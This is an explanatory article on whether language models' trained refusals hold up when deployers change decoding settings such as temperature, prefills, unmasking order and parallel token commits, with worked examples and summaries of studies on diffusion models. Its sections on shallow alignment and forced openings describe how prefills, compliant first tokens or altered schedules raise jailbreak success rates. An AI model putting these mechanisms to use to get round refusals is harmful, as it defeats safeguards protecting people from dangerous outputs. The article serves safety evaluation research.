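# Do safety guarantees survive changes to inference-time decoding schedules?

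## What is a decoding schedule, and who sets it?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A separate program uses these probabilities to pick tokens and feeds the growing text back to the network until the response is complete. Engineers call this decoding. The decoding schedule is the set of run-time rules that determine the order in which the program picks tokens, how many it picks at a time, how random each pick is, and whether it may change a token later.

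Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. They train and test these refusals under particular decoding settings, but whoever runs the model can later change the settings without changing its weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Whether the refusals survive has to be tested by experiment. The answer is least certain for diffusion language models, a newer type that can fill in a response in any order. There is some reason to expect refusals to fail, because safety training often changes mainly the first tokens or first steps of a response (researchers call this shallow alignment), and a new schedule can change what the model generates first.

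### One token after another

Most language models in use are left-to-right models, which produce one token after another in reading order. The technical literature calls them autoregressive. For a prompt $c$ and a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, such a model multiplies together one probability per token:

$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the prompt and on every earlier token. To get the factor, the network computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the decoding program turns the scores into probabilities:

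$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. Greedy decoding corresponds to this limit and always takes the most probable token. At any other setting, the program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

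Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Google points out in its documentation for app developers that a top-k of 1 means taking the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches p. In the three-token example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities total 0.91, so the third can never be drawn.

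Because of the random draw, one prompt can produce many different responses. Developers who want repeatable output can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. But Google Cloud promises only a best effort to return the same response, according to its *Content generation parameters*, and changing the temperature can alter the text even with the same seed.

A left-to-right model generates text in a fixed order, so its schedule consists of temperature, the two cutoffs, a length limit, and whether to use a prefill, which is text that someone places at the start of the response before generation begins.

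### Filling in a masked response

A diffusion language model starts from a response made entirely of blanks and fills it in over several steps. Its training explains why it can do so in any order. As Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, describe it, the training program takes an ordinary text $x_0$, draws a rate $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $\lambda$. The network then has to predict the hidden tokens from the damaged text $x_\lambda$, and training minimizes

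$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i \,\text{masked}} \log q_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_\lambda)\right]$$

where $q_\theta$ stands for the network's predicted probabilities. The factor $1/\lambda$ keeps lightly and heavily masked texts on the same scale. Since the masks fall at random, the network practises on gaps at every position, with anything from almost all to almost none of the text visible.

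Generation runs this in reverse:

1. The program sets up the prompt, followed by a response with a fixed number of positions, every one of them masked.
2. The network reads the prompt and the partial response and outputs a probability distribution over tokens for every masked position at once.
3. The program chooses one or more masked positions and commits a token at each, which means that later steps treat the token as given.
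4. If masks remain, the program returns to the second step.

Implementations differ in a detail of the third step. In the version that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, formalize, a rule first picks a position and the program then draws a token for it. In the commoner version the program draws a candidate token at every masked position and afterwards decides which candidates to keep. Either way the run leaves behind an unmasking order, the sequence in which positions received their tokens. Xu and colleagues write it $\sigma = (i_1, \ldots, i_n)$, and the probability of a text $x$ along that order is again a product:

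$$p_\theta(x \mid \sigma) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_{i_t} \mid x_{i_1}, \ldots, x_{i_{t-1}})$$

Every factor is also conditioned on the prompt. When $\sigma = (1, 2, \ldots, n)$, the formula has the same form as a left-to-right model's.

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the role of decoding order. Somebody asks where a friend lives, and the response has four positions. The network assigns a probability of 0.99 to "In" at the first position and 0.98 to a comma at the third, and neither token indicates the place. At the second position, it assigns 0.40 to Paris, 0.35 to Rome and 0.25 to Milan. At the fourth, it assigns 0.60 to Italy, since Rome and Milan are both there, and 0.40 to France. Decoding is greedy and commits one token per step.

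| Step | Left to right | Most confident position first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 1: "In" (0.99) | Position 1: "In" (0.99) |
| 2 | Position 2: "Paris" (0.40) | Position 3: comma (0.98) |
| 3 | Position 3: comma (0.98) | Position 4: "Italy" (0.60) |
| 4 | Position 4: "France" (1.00) | Position 2: "Rome" (0.58) |
| Result | In Paris, France | In Rome, Italy |

The last entry in the right-hand column is 0.58 because, once Italy is in place, Paris drops out and Rome has 0.35 of the remaining 0.60. Both columns use the same weights, prompt and greedy rule, without randomness, but they give different answers, both in good English.

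Greedy decoding causes the difference here. If the program drew tokens at random at temperature 1, each order would produce "In Rome, Italy" equally often (0.35 times 1 going left to right, 0.60 times 0.58 going the other way). Xu and colleagues prove more generally that with a perfect network, whose predictions match the true distribution of texts, every one-at-a-time order yields the same distribution of outputs. Actual networks' predictions are more reliable along some orders than along others. So in practice order matters because of both greedy picks and faulty predictions, and a deployment can easily have both.

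Committing several tokens in one step adds a further way to go wrong. If the program fills the second and fourth positions together, each with its most probable token, the response reads "In Paris, Italy". Zoabi, Ringel and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Parallel Decoding for Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, use the term commit set for the positions that the program fills in one step, and they trace the problem to an approximation. The network predicts each masked position independently of the others, so the program in effect multiplies the separate probabilities:

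$$p_\theta(x_{\mathcal{C}} \mid x_t) \approx \prod_{i \in \mathcal{C}} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the commit set and $x_t$ the partly masked text. For Paris with Italy that gives 0.40 times 0.60, or 0.24, to a pair whose true probability in the example is zero. The approximation is harmless only when the positions in the set have no bearing on one another.

### The settings of a diffusion model

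The deployer, meaning the person or company that runs the model, can choose everything in the third step of the loop at run time. *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (Sakurai, Xu and Yoon, 2026) gives a typical configuration: LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters and public weights, run with a response length of 256 positions, a block length of 32 and greedy picks. The table lists what a deployer can set.

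| Setting | What it decides | Typical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Which masked positions to commit next | Highest confidence, lowest entropy, random, left to right |
| Number of steps | How many tokens the program commits per step | 64 steps for 256 positions, so four at a time |
| Block length | The size of the segments that the program fills one after another from left to right | 32 |
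| Response length | How many masked positions the response starts with | 256 |
| Temperature | How much chance enters the choice of each token | Zero (greedy) or higher |
| Reopening | Whether the program may mask a committed token again | Off or on |

Studies of refusals compare the selection rules by name, so the rules need exact definitions. The confidence at a position is the highest probability that the network gives to any token there. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary, and an entropy rule fills in the positions with the lowest entropy first. Some decoders instead use the margin, which is the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens. In the example above, the country has a confidence of 0.60, a margin of 0.20 and an entropy of 0.67, while the city has a confidence of 0.40, a margin of 0.05 and an entropy of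 1.08, so all three rules fill in the country before the city.

Confidence, margin and entropy rules can disagree about which position to commit first. Suppose two tokens have probability 0.50 each at one position, while at another, one token has 0.55 and nine others have 0.05 each. Confidence and margin rules select the second position, and an entropy rule selects the first. A random rule chooses a position without using the predictions, and a left-to-right rule takes the leftmost mask. Jeung and colleagues also list a right-to-left rule.

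Block length restricts which positions any unmasking rule can choose from. With 256 positions and blocks of 32, the program fills eight blocks in order, so position 40 has to wait until the first 32 positions are full, however high its confidence score. A block length of 1 makes a diffusion model generate from left to right, and a block as long as the response removes the restriction. Two deployers can therefore both report "confidence-based decoding" and get quite different unmasking orders if their block lengths differ.

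The program running a masked diffusion model must set the response length in advance by laying out masked positions, and the model fills any surplus with end-of-text tokens. A left-to-right model has no exact counterpart to this setting because it can stop when the response is finished. Increasing the length without adding steps also means more tokens per step, so the two settings interact.

The term "remasking" is confusing because researchers use it for two different operations. Under low-confidence remasking, a common rule for LLaDA, the program draws a candidate at every masked position, keeps the most confident candidates and masks the rest again. In the example, the first step produces the candidates "In", "Paris", a comma and "Italy". The program keeps "In" and masks the other three again. Those three were never committed to the response, and tokens already committed do not change.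 Low-confidence remasking is therefore a rule for selecting which candidates to keep. Random remasking follows the same procedure but selects them at random.

Reopening is the operation that undoes a commitment. The program masks a token it committed in an earlier step, and the network predicts it again using everything written since. Reopening the second position of "In Paris, Italy" would give "Rome" a chance to replace "Paris". Sakurai and colleagues note that the fast decoders they examine never revise a committed token, so errors persist to the end. That permanence also protects a committed refusal, and reopening removes the protection.

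### Why people change the schedule

The most common reason to change a decoding schedule is speed. Each step needs a full run of the network, so a program that commits one token per step runs the network 256 times for a response of 256 positions. To reduce the number of runs, engineers replace the fixed number of steps with a commit threshold. At every step, the program commits all positions whose confidence exceeds the threshold, so easy stretches of text take fewer steps than hard ones. Sakurai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 to generate the reference runs for their study.

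A newer approach is to train a small second network, called an unmasking policy, to make the decision. Sakurai and colleagues trained such policies for LLaDA on mathematics problems and counted how many runs each needed to reach 98 percent of the accuracy of one-at-a-time decoding. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a policy that saw only LLaDA's confidence needed 52.9 runs, while one that also saw its internal activations needed 42.1. A policy with up to 7.5 million parameters adds about 1.5 milliseconds per step, and cutting the number of runs by a tenth is enough to offset that time. Their best policy has 856,000 parameters, about 0.01 percent as many as LLaDA.

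The same study provides direct evidence that timing alone can change the text a model passes through during decoding, even when every token is correct. Earlier policies learned to commit a token as soon as the prediction matched the final text of a reference run, on the assumption that a correct token can do no harm. Sakurai and colleagues found that 28.7 percent of the tokens that meet this criterion, if committed that early, lead to a partial text that the reference run never passed through. The early token changes the input to every later step, though some of these altered runs presumably end in the same response.

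Zoabi and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when they decode faster. Their method needs no training and makes the program less likely to commit two positions together when the network's predictions for them are similar. They compared it with a slow entropy rule and three other fast rules on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, its successor LLaDA-1.5, and Dream, another open diffusion model with 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, all three models ran nearly five times as fast with this method as with the entropy rule, but accuracy fell from 79.15 to 76.34 percent for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, from 81.80 to 80.74 percent for LLaDA-1.5, and from 75.51 to 74.90 percent for Dream.

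Those losses are small, but a schedule's effect can vary by task. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, LLaDA-1.5 scored 39.2 percent under the entropy rule and between 37.4 and 38.6 under three of the four fast rules. Under the fourth, KLASS, it scored only 29.8, although the same rule lowered its GSM8K score by less than two and a half points. On the harder MATH benchmark, Dream's score rose from 38.30 to 40.44 percent with the faster method. A good score on one task under a new schedule is therefore weak evidence about another task, especially one as different from arithmetic as refusing harmful requests.

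The second motive is accuracy. Xu and colleagues left the diffusion model's weights frozen and trained a policy to choose which position to fill next. They rewarded each order by the log-probability that the frozen model gives a known correct text when its positions are filled in that order. On Sudoku, with a one-billion-parameter model, the learned policy solved 91.8 percent of puzzles, compared with 82.0 percent under the best fixed rule. They also report a Sudoku score of 97.5 percent, but that required further training of the model itself. On GSM8K, LLaDA-8B improved from 64 to 76 percent. The gain on MBPP was slight, from 39.5 to 41 percent. They also found that orders designed by experts to follow human logic could do worse than learned ones.

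Twelve points on GSM8K is a large change to get from decoding order alone. Deployers have good reason to experiment with schedules, because improvements of that size usually require a new round of training. But engineers who tune schedules this way are watching mathematics and code benchmarks, so they could easily miss a loss of refusals.

People usually change the temperature to make the output more or less varied. Google describes low values as giving more deterministic responses and high values as giving more diverse or creative ones. Developers lower it for tasks with one right answer. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant wants the control back for classification, judgements and error-free code, where randomly drawing a second-best token harms the result.

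### Hosted models and open weights

Who can make these changes depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an API, an interface for programs that accepts only the settings the provider offers. Over 2026 the large providers have stopped offering most decoding settings.

Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini API on July 21. *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, a guide to the model that Google released in October, tells developers to remove all three from their requests because the service ignores them. Developers can still set a limit on output length and a "thinking level", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Google Cloud gives the same instruction for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and also tells developers to remove prefills. Its explanation, written for the earlier Gemini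 3 series, is that "the model manages its own sampling for optimal results".

Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 5 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, as it already did for Claude Opus 4.7. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud service accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or none, and a top-p of at least 0.99. Anthropic also rejects prefills on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For people who test refusals, returning an error is more useful than ignoring the setting without notice. Google ignores a temperature of zero sent to Gemini 4 Argon and uses its own setting, so a tester may mistakenly record the response as greedy.

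OpenAI's practice is less uniform. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message indicating that only the default temperature of 1 is available. The developers of LiteLLM, software that forwards requests to many providers, warn that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature. A developer in the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reports that several other OpenAI models accept temperature and top-p once the user turns reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as that model's lowest reasoning level, so users can't turn its reasoning off. The Chinese company Moonshot AI lists temperature and top-p as fixed for its hosted model Kimi K2.6.

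Users of Inception's commercial diffusion models, the Mercury series, can change some settings, but Inception decides the decoding schedule. Blackbox AI, a reseller, lists Mercury 2 as a closed-weight model. Users can set its temperature, which they mostly can no longer do with the big left-to-right models. LiteLLM's documentation also lists a token limit, a reasoning level, a switch for the lowest latency and a switch that shows the intermediate denoising steps as they happen, but it doesn't list unmasking order, number of steps or block length. For the newer Mercury 2.5, Vercel documents temperature, an output limit and a reasoning level.

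The provider of a hosted model can still change the schedule at any time, for any of the reasons above, and users would have no direct way to tell. But a closed API leaves the choice to one party, which can test refusals again before it switches.

With open weights, nobody holds that position. Anyone who downloads LLaDA or Dream also runs the decoding program and can edit it. All the experiments described above depended on this freedom. Sakurai and colleagues swept commit thresholds, Zoabi and colleagues swapped the selection rule on three models, and Xu and colleagues used a second network to choose the order, all without asking the models' developers for anything. The developer of an open model can recommend a schedule and test refusals under it, but can't make anyone use it. The same is true of temperature and prefills in left-to-right models with public weights.

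### How researchers measure refusals

A refusal is a response that declines a harmful request. To count refusals over hundreds of requests, researchers use a judge, which is a model or fixed rule that labels each response as harmful, safe or a refusal. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a response the judge labels harmful. Researchers use the term even when they add no attack technique to the request, as in the zero-shot condition of Jeung and colleagues. In that condition, the attack success rate, averaged over three random seeds, is 14.6 percent for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 0.2 percent for Dream.

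The judge matters especially when the schedule changes, because an aggressive schedule can garble the text, with errors like "In Paris, Italy" on a larger scale. A judge that checks for stock refusal phrases may count a garbled response as a successful attack because it contains none, while one that checks for usable harmful content may count the same response as safe. A schedule can therefore appear to weaken or strengthen a model's refusals when it has only made the text less coherent.

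"Safety guarantee" is a strong phrase for what such measurements support. For refusals, it means an attack success rate measured with a particular decoding schedule, set of requests and judge. This does not prove that the model will refuse, and a developer who has measured the rate under one schedule has, strictly speaking, made no claim about any other.

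## Why would the order of generation affect a refusal?

With a perfect network, as Xu and colleagues proved, every one-at-a-time order yields the same distribution of texts. The reason is the chain rule of probability. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$ of a response, it gives

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b)$$

The same holds for a response of any length, since every order factors the same joint probability. A program that samples at temperature 1 from exact conditionals (the probabilities of each token given the tokens already committed) will therefore refuse equally often whatever order it uses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from this ideal case in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* and examine what causes it to fail.

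In practice, three things can make the output depend on the order of generation: greedy decoding (or any temperature other than 1), committing several tokens at once, and learned conditionals that don't fully agree with one another. Greedy decoding and committing several tokens at once cause this problem even with a perfect network, as the Paris and Rome example showed, and they can affect a refusal in the same way.

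### A refusal that depends on the starting point

Suppose a model is almost as likely to comply with a harmful request as to refuse it. In this made-up example, the first token of the response begins a refusal with probability 0.55 and a compliant answer with probability 0.45. At a later position, the word "step" has probability 0.40, another compliant word has 0.05, and five refusal wordings have 0.11 each. The compliant words occur only in responses that comply, and the refusal wordings only in responses that refuse. The probabilities are consistent because the five refusal wordings add up to 0.55, the same as the probability that the first token begins a refusal.

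If greedy decoding fills the opening first, it chooses the refusal, which has a probability of 0.55 against 0.45 for compliance. That rules out the compliant words at the later position, which then receives one of the refusal wordings. If greedy decoding fills the later position first, it chooses "step", which has a probability of 0.40 against 0.11 for a refusal wording. Only a compliant opening fits with "step", so the response complies.

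Refusal has the same total probability at both positions, but a single token holds all of it at the opening, while five wordings share it at the later position. Greedy decoding compares individual tokens without regard to meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) named the general problem. Different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability, so an answer with several wordings can lose to a less likely answer that has only one.

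The most probable complete response in the example is the compliant one with "step", at 0.40, since each particular refusal has only 0.11. Greedy decoding from the opening misses it. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) makes the general point that lowering the temperature token by token, even to zero, need not produce the most probable text. So the refusal here is partly a result of greedy decoding choosing each token without considering later ones, and a better search for the most probable text would produce the compliant response instead.

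Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, describes greedy decoding as a chain of local decisions in which one low-probability step can prevent the whole text from being generated. Suppose a particular two-step refusal has probability 0.11 in either order. If the opening is generated first, the steps have probabilities 0.55 and 0.20. If the later position is generated first, they have probabilities 0.11 and 1.00, and greedy decoding fails at the first step. Yao proves that, for a fixed product of step probabilities, greedy decoding is most likely to recover a text when all the steps have equal probability, assuming that success at each step is independent of success at the others.

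Temperatures between these extremes give intermediate results. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so from the opening the chance of refusing is 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025), or about 60 percent. The table gives the chance of a refusal in the example.

| Temperature | Opening first | Later position first |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 27% |
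| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 53% | 66% |

The two orders agree only at temperature 1. At higher temperatures the ranking reverses, because flattening the probabilities favours the side with more wordings. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), when temperature is applied to each token separately, raising it can even make a language model's output less varied overall.

The example shows that order can matter, but not which order is safer. If we swap the labels "refuse" and "comply", greedy decoding complies from the opening and refuses from the later position. The outcome depends on whether refusals or compliant responses vary more in wording at the position the program fills first. LLaDA's refusals are quite uniform. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97.44 percent of LLaDA-8B-Instruct's safe responses to harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark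 followed one apologetic pattern, so a five-way split is probably unusual near the start of its refusals.

The decoding rule can produce either result without a deployer choosing the starting point by hand. The opening has higher confidence than the later position (0.55 against 0.40) and lower entropy (0.69 against 1.73), so the confidence rule and the entropy rule both fill in the opening first, and the response is a refusal. The later position has the larger margin (0.29 against 0.10), so a margin rule fills in "step" there first, and the response is compliant.

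Yao's measurements suggest that these particular rules seldom produce very different orders in practice. He used LLaDA-2.1-mini, a newer model in the LLaDA series, with blocks of 32 positions and one token per step. Apart from end-of-text tokens, the confidence and margin rules both filled positions in nearly the same order as a left-to-right rule. Random order was the outlier, and its text was much less predictable to a separate language model, with a perplexity of 11.65 against about 7.5 for the other three rules (lower means more predictable). Two schedules with different names can therefore be almost identical, and comparing only those two is a weak test of whether order matters.

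### Committing both positions at once

If the program fills both positions of the example in a single greedy step, it pairs a refusing opening with "step", a combination whose true probability is zero. Random draws at temperature 1 don't solve this, because 49.5 percent of responses (2 × 0.55 × 0.45) would still open one way and continue the other.

This error produced "In Paris, Italy". *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that it remains even when the prediction at each position is exact. Zhang and colleagues prove that eliminating it completely requires a checking procedure, and that the expected amount of computation for the checking grows exponentially with the strength of the dependence between the tokens.

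The approximation works well when the model's confidence is near 1. *Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier theory showing that the product of separate probabilities is then close to the true joint probability. Confidence is that high in the easy stretches of a text, which is why fast schedules lose little accuracy on arithmetic. It is much lower when a request leaves the model with a nearly even choice, such as a 0.55 probability of refusing and 0.45 of complying.

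A response that opens with an apology and then gives instructions is also hard to score. A rule that searches for an apology would count it as a refusal. Wang and colleagues told their human evaluators to read the whole response and count these cases as unsafe.

### Predictions that contradict one another

So far the network has been perfect. A trained diffusion model can also assign different probabilities to the same text depending on the order in which it fills the text in, and a left-to-right model can't. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why by counting. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and a length of $L$, a probability distribution over texts has $|V|^L - 1$ free numbers. A left-to-right model outputs exactly that many, so whatever it learns describes one distribution. A model that fills in masks has far more to say. Its predictions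 of a single token from all the others already come to

$$L \times (|V|^L - |V|^{L-1})$$

free numbers, before any prediction with two or more masks.

In the simplest case, the text has two words, each "yes" or "no". Three probabilities are enough to determine the distribution, but a masked model outputs six: one for each word on its own, and two for each word given the other. These six can be inconsistent. In an example from *CONTESTS* (2024), the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 as the second word, and 0.9 as the first word given that the second is "yes". A program that starts with the second word would therefore write "yes yes" 81% of the time. But the model gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1 as the first word, and 0.1 as the second word given that the first is "yes", so a program that starts with the first word would write "yes yes" 1% of the time.

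Contradictions that large are rare in trained networks, but smaller ones are common. Young and colleagues tested UL2-20B, an older masked model, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. When they masked the same question in two different ways, the model's two predictions favoured different answers 14 percent of the time on average.

Yao measured the effect in a current diffusion model. He gave LLaDA-2.1-mini the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts and computed the probability of the next 128 tokens in several orders. If the model's conditional probabilities were consistent, every order would have given the same result. Instead, the average log-probability per token ranged from −3.00 for left-to-right order to −3.49 for an order that always reveals the least expected token first, which changes the typical probability of a token by a factor of 1.6. The lowest-scoring order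 can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the text in advance, so the range among usable orders is narrower.

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a single trained network defines a family of distributions over texts, one for each unmasking rule. The usual estimate of a text's probability under a diffusion model assumes random order, so it measures the wrong distribution for LLaDA and Dream, which normally run with rules based on confidence. When Turok and colleagues scored LLaDA-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions in the order that the deployed rule follows, accuracy rose on all six tasks, by up to 9.7 points.

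Zhang and colleagues show how a network's prediction errors add up along an order. They measure the distance between two distributions by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when the two are identical. For an order $\pi$, the total error of the generated text is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta^\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim p_\theta^\pi}\left[\epsilon_\theta(h_t)\right]$$

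where $T$ here is the number of tokens, $h_t$ is the partial text before step $t$ and $\epsilon_\theta(h_t)$ is the network's error in predicting the next token from it. Each error counts in proportion to how often the program reaches the partial text where it occurs, and the order determines which partial texts it reaches. Suppose a network predicts badly when the end of a response is already there and the opening is still blank. Left-to-right decoding never produces such a text and never pays for the weakness, whereas right-to-left decoding produces one at every step.

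Zhang and colleagues use a bound on this sum to argue for filling in the easiest positions first, and they find that the benefit grows as the network gets worse. But they measure error as distance from the data distribution. A rule that reduces this distance will make text more fluent and arithmetic more accurate, but there is no particular reason to expect it to preserve refusals.

### Why safety training stays near the start

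These mechanisms apply to any property of a text, but refusals are more exposed than most because they depend on how a response begins. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that safety training in left-to-right models mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. If the response opens with a refusal, the rest continues it, but if something forces a different opening, the model often complies. They called this shallow alignment. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models this way and says that attacks using prefills or decoding settings target this weakness.

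In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) define a shallowly aligned model as one that matches the safe training data over the first few tokens but, beyond some later point, makes almost the same predictions as the base model, the version before safety training. They argue that this happens because the base model can already continue a refusal.

Training minimizes $-\log p$ for each token of a sample refusal, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the token's score is $p - 1$. If the base model gives an opening apology a probability of 0.10, the derivative is $-0.90$. For a token in the middle of the refusal that the base model already predicts with probability 0.99, it is only $-0.01$. Training therefore changes the model's predictions for the opening but barely changes them for the rest. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this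 for two common training methods, supervised fine-tuning (imitating sample responses) and direct preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse responses).

Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the base model's later predictions are nearly certain, but the probabilities they measured were lower. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave sharply higher probabilities to the next token after the first few positions. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are already high in ordinary prose, where many continuations would be acceptable. The rise was similar for refusals and harmful responses, so the tendency to continue in the same way helps maintain either kind of response once it has started. They also found that a short harmful passage can make a response harmful even after a long refusal, so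 a safe opening is not enough by itself.

A left-to-right model commits tokens in the order they appear in the text, but a diffusion model can commit its first tokens at any position. "Shallow" could therefore refer to the first positions in the response or to the first generation steps, and changing the order affects refusals differently in the two cases.

### First positions or first steps

Jeung and colleagues adapted Qi's measurement to diffusion models. They took 150 harmful prompts from a dataset called BeaverTails, and LLaDA's base model wrote a harmful response to each. Then they rebuilt every response one token at a time from a blank. At each step they compared the aligned model's prediction for the next position with the base model's:

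$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_\theta^{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{S})_{i} \,\|\, q_\theta^{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{S})_{i}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_S$ is the part of the harmful response already in place, and $i$ is the next position. A large value means safety training still has an effect at that point.

Jeung and colleagues ran this comparison for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5 in three orders: left to right, most confident first, and random. For both models, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then dropped quickly in all three orders. They conclude that the alignment is not robust to order, but the curves support a different interpretation at least as well. The effect of safety training fades at a similar rate in every order, including the random one, where the first tokens can appear anywhere in the response. So the number of harmful tokens already in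 place seems to matter more than their positions.

The method also limits conclusions about refusal rates. Jeung and colleagues inserted harmful tokens into the response and measured how the aligned model reacted. The divergence curves would look the same even if the model, without this intervention, committed such tokens often in one order and hardly ever in another.

In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) forced the first word of LLaDA-8B-Instruct's response to be "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of generation. The prompts were jailbreak requests, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's training. The model generated each 128-position response as a single block, in 64 steps at a temperature of 0.5. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled the finished response.

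The earlier "Sorry" was inserted, the more it helped. An early insertion cut the attack success rate by about 22.6 percentage points more than one in the middle of the run. In the same study's main tests, which used the same settings and source of requests, LLaDA's attack success rate without any intervention was 23.95 percent. If the starting rate was similar here, inserting "Sorry" in the middle of the run did almost nothing. By step 32 the program has committed about half of the 128 tokens, and putting an apology in front of them changes little.

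Li and colleagues also found that opening with compliant words raised the attack success rate by 76.9 points, while opening with "Sorry" lowered it by 24.3. This doesn't show that a compliant opening has three times the effect, because they tested the two openings on different kinds of requests. They tested the compliant opening on plain harmful requests, which LLaDA mostly refuses, so the rate could rise a lot. They tested "Sorry" on jailbreak requests, where the rate could fall only to zero.

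Wang and colleagues ran a related test that intervened less. They tested the base and aligned versions of LLaDA and Dream on 100 harmful requests, some of them altered by an attack designed for diffusion models. At one chosen step between 1 and 64, the program checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any masked position. If so, it committed that word immediately, and otherwise it changed nothing. In the base models, committing a refusal word in the first few steps lowered the attack success rate, but after step 8 the rate gradually returned to its original level. In the aligned models, the benefit lasted until somewhere between steps 16 and 32.

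In this design, the program could act only when a refusal word was already the top prediction somewhere, which may be less common late in a run. Part of the fading could therefore come from fewer interventions rather than weaker ones. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting their word every time, and they found the same decline, so timing very likely has an effect of its own. Position also matters. When Wang and colleagues fixed a whole phrase before the first step, it had the most influence near the start of the response.

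### Refusal words that the program never commits

To see what happens when no one inserts a refusal word, Wang and colleagues tracked the predictions of LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream during ordinary runs. They first built a list of refusal tokens for each model. They started with the tokens that safety training had made more likely in the first eight steps and first eight positions, then removed any that were also common when the model answered programming tasks.

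They then recorded three things over the first 16 positions. A response contains a refusal signal if a token from the list is the top prediction at one of these positions at any step, even if the program never commits it. The commit rate is the share of responses in which the program commits a listed token. Persistence is the longest run of consecutive steps, before the program fills the position, in which the listed tokens' combined probability stays above its normal level on harmless prompts.

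| Responses | Contain a refusal signal | Commit a refusal token | Mean persistence (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98.0% | 4.1% | 7.41 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100.0% | 98.0% | 21.28 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96.0% | 2.0% | 4.86 |
| Dream, safe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 18.77 |

In almost every unsafe response, a refusal token ranked highest at some position during generation, but the program almost never committed it. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that unsafe responses come less from a lack of refusal signals than from signals that are too weak or brief.

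The 98 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one listed token leading at one of 16 positions for a single step is enough to count. LLaDA's ten strongest refusal tokens also include "but", "information" and "provide", which a compliant response can easily contain. The gap in commit rates partly follows from the labeling, because the judge will usually label a response safe if it commits refusal words. Persistence is more informative, although cause and effect are hard to separate there too. A run of steps ends when the program commits something else at the position, so short runs could result from early compliant commits or from weak refusal signals.

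Li and colleagues found something similar inside the network. They examined the first three steps and first eight positions for five requests of each type. With jailbreak requests, tokens such as "sorry" and "Here" both had high probability in one of LLaDA's late layers, at different positions. This resembles the worked example, where the answer depends on which position the program fills first. By the output layer, the only one the decoding program reads, the predictions had shifted towards either refusal or compliance. Five requests are too few to show how often the conflict persists to the output layer.

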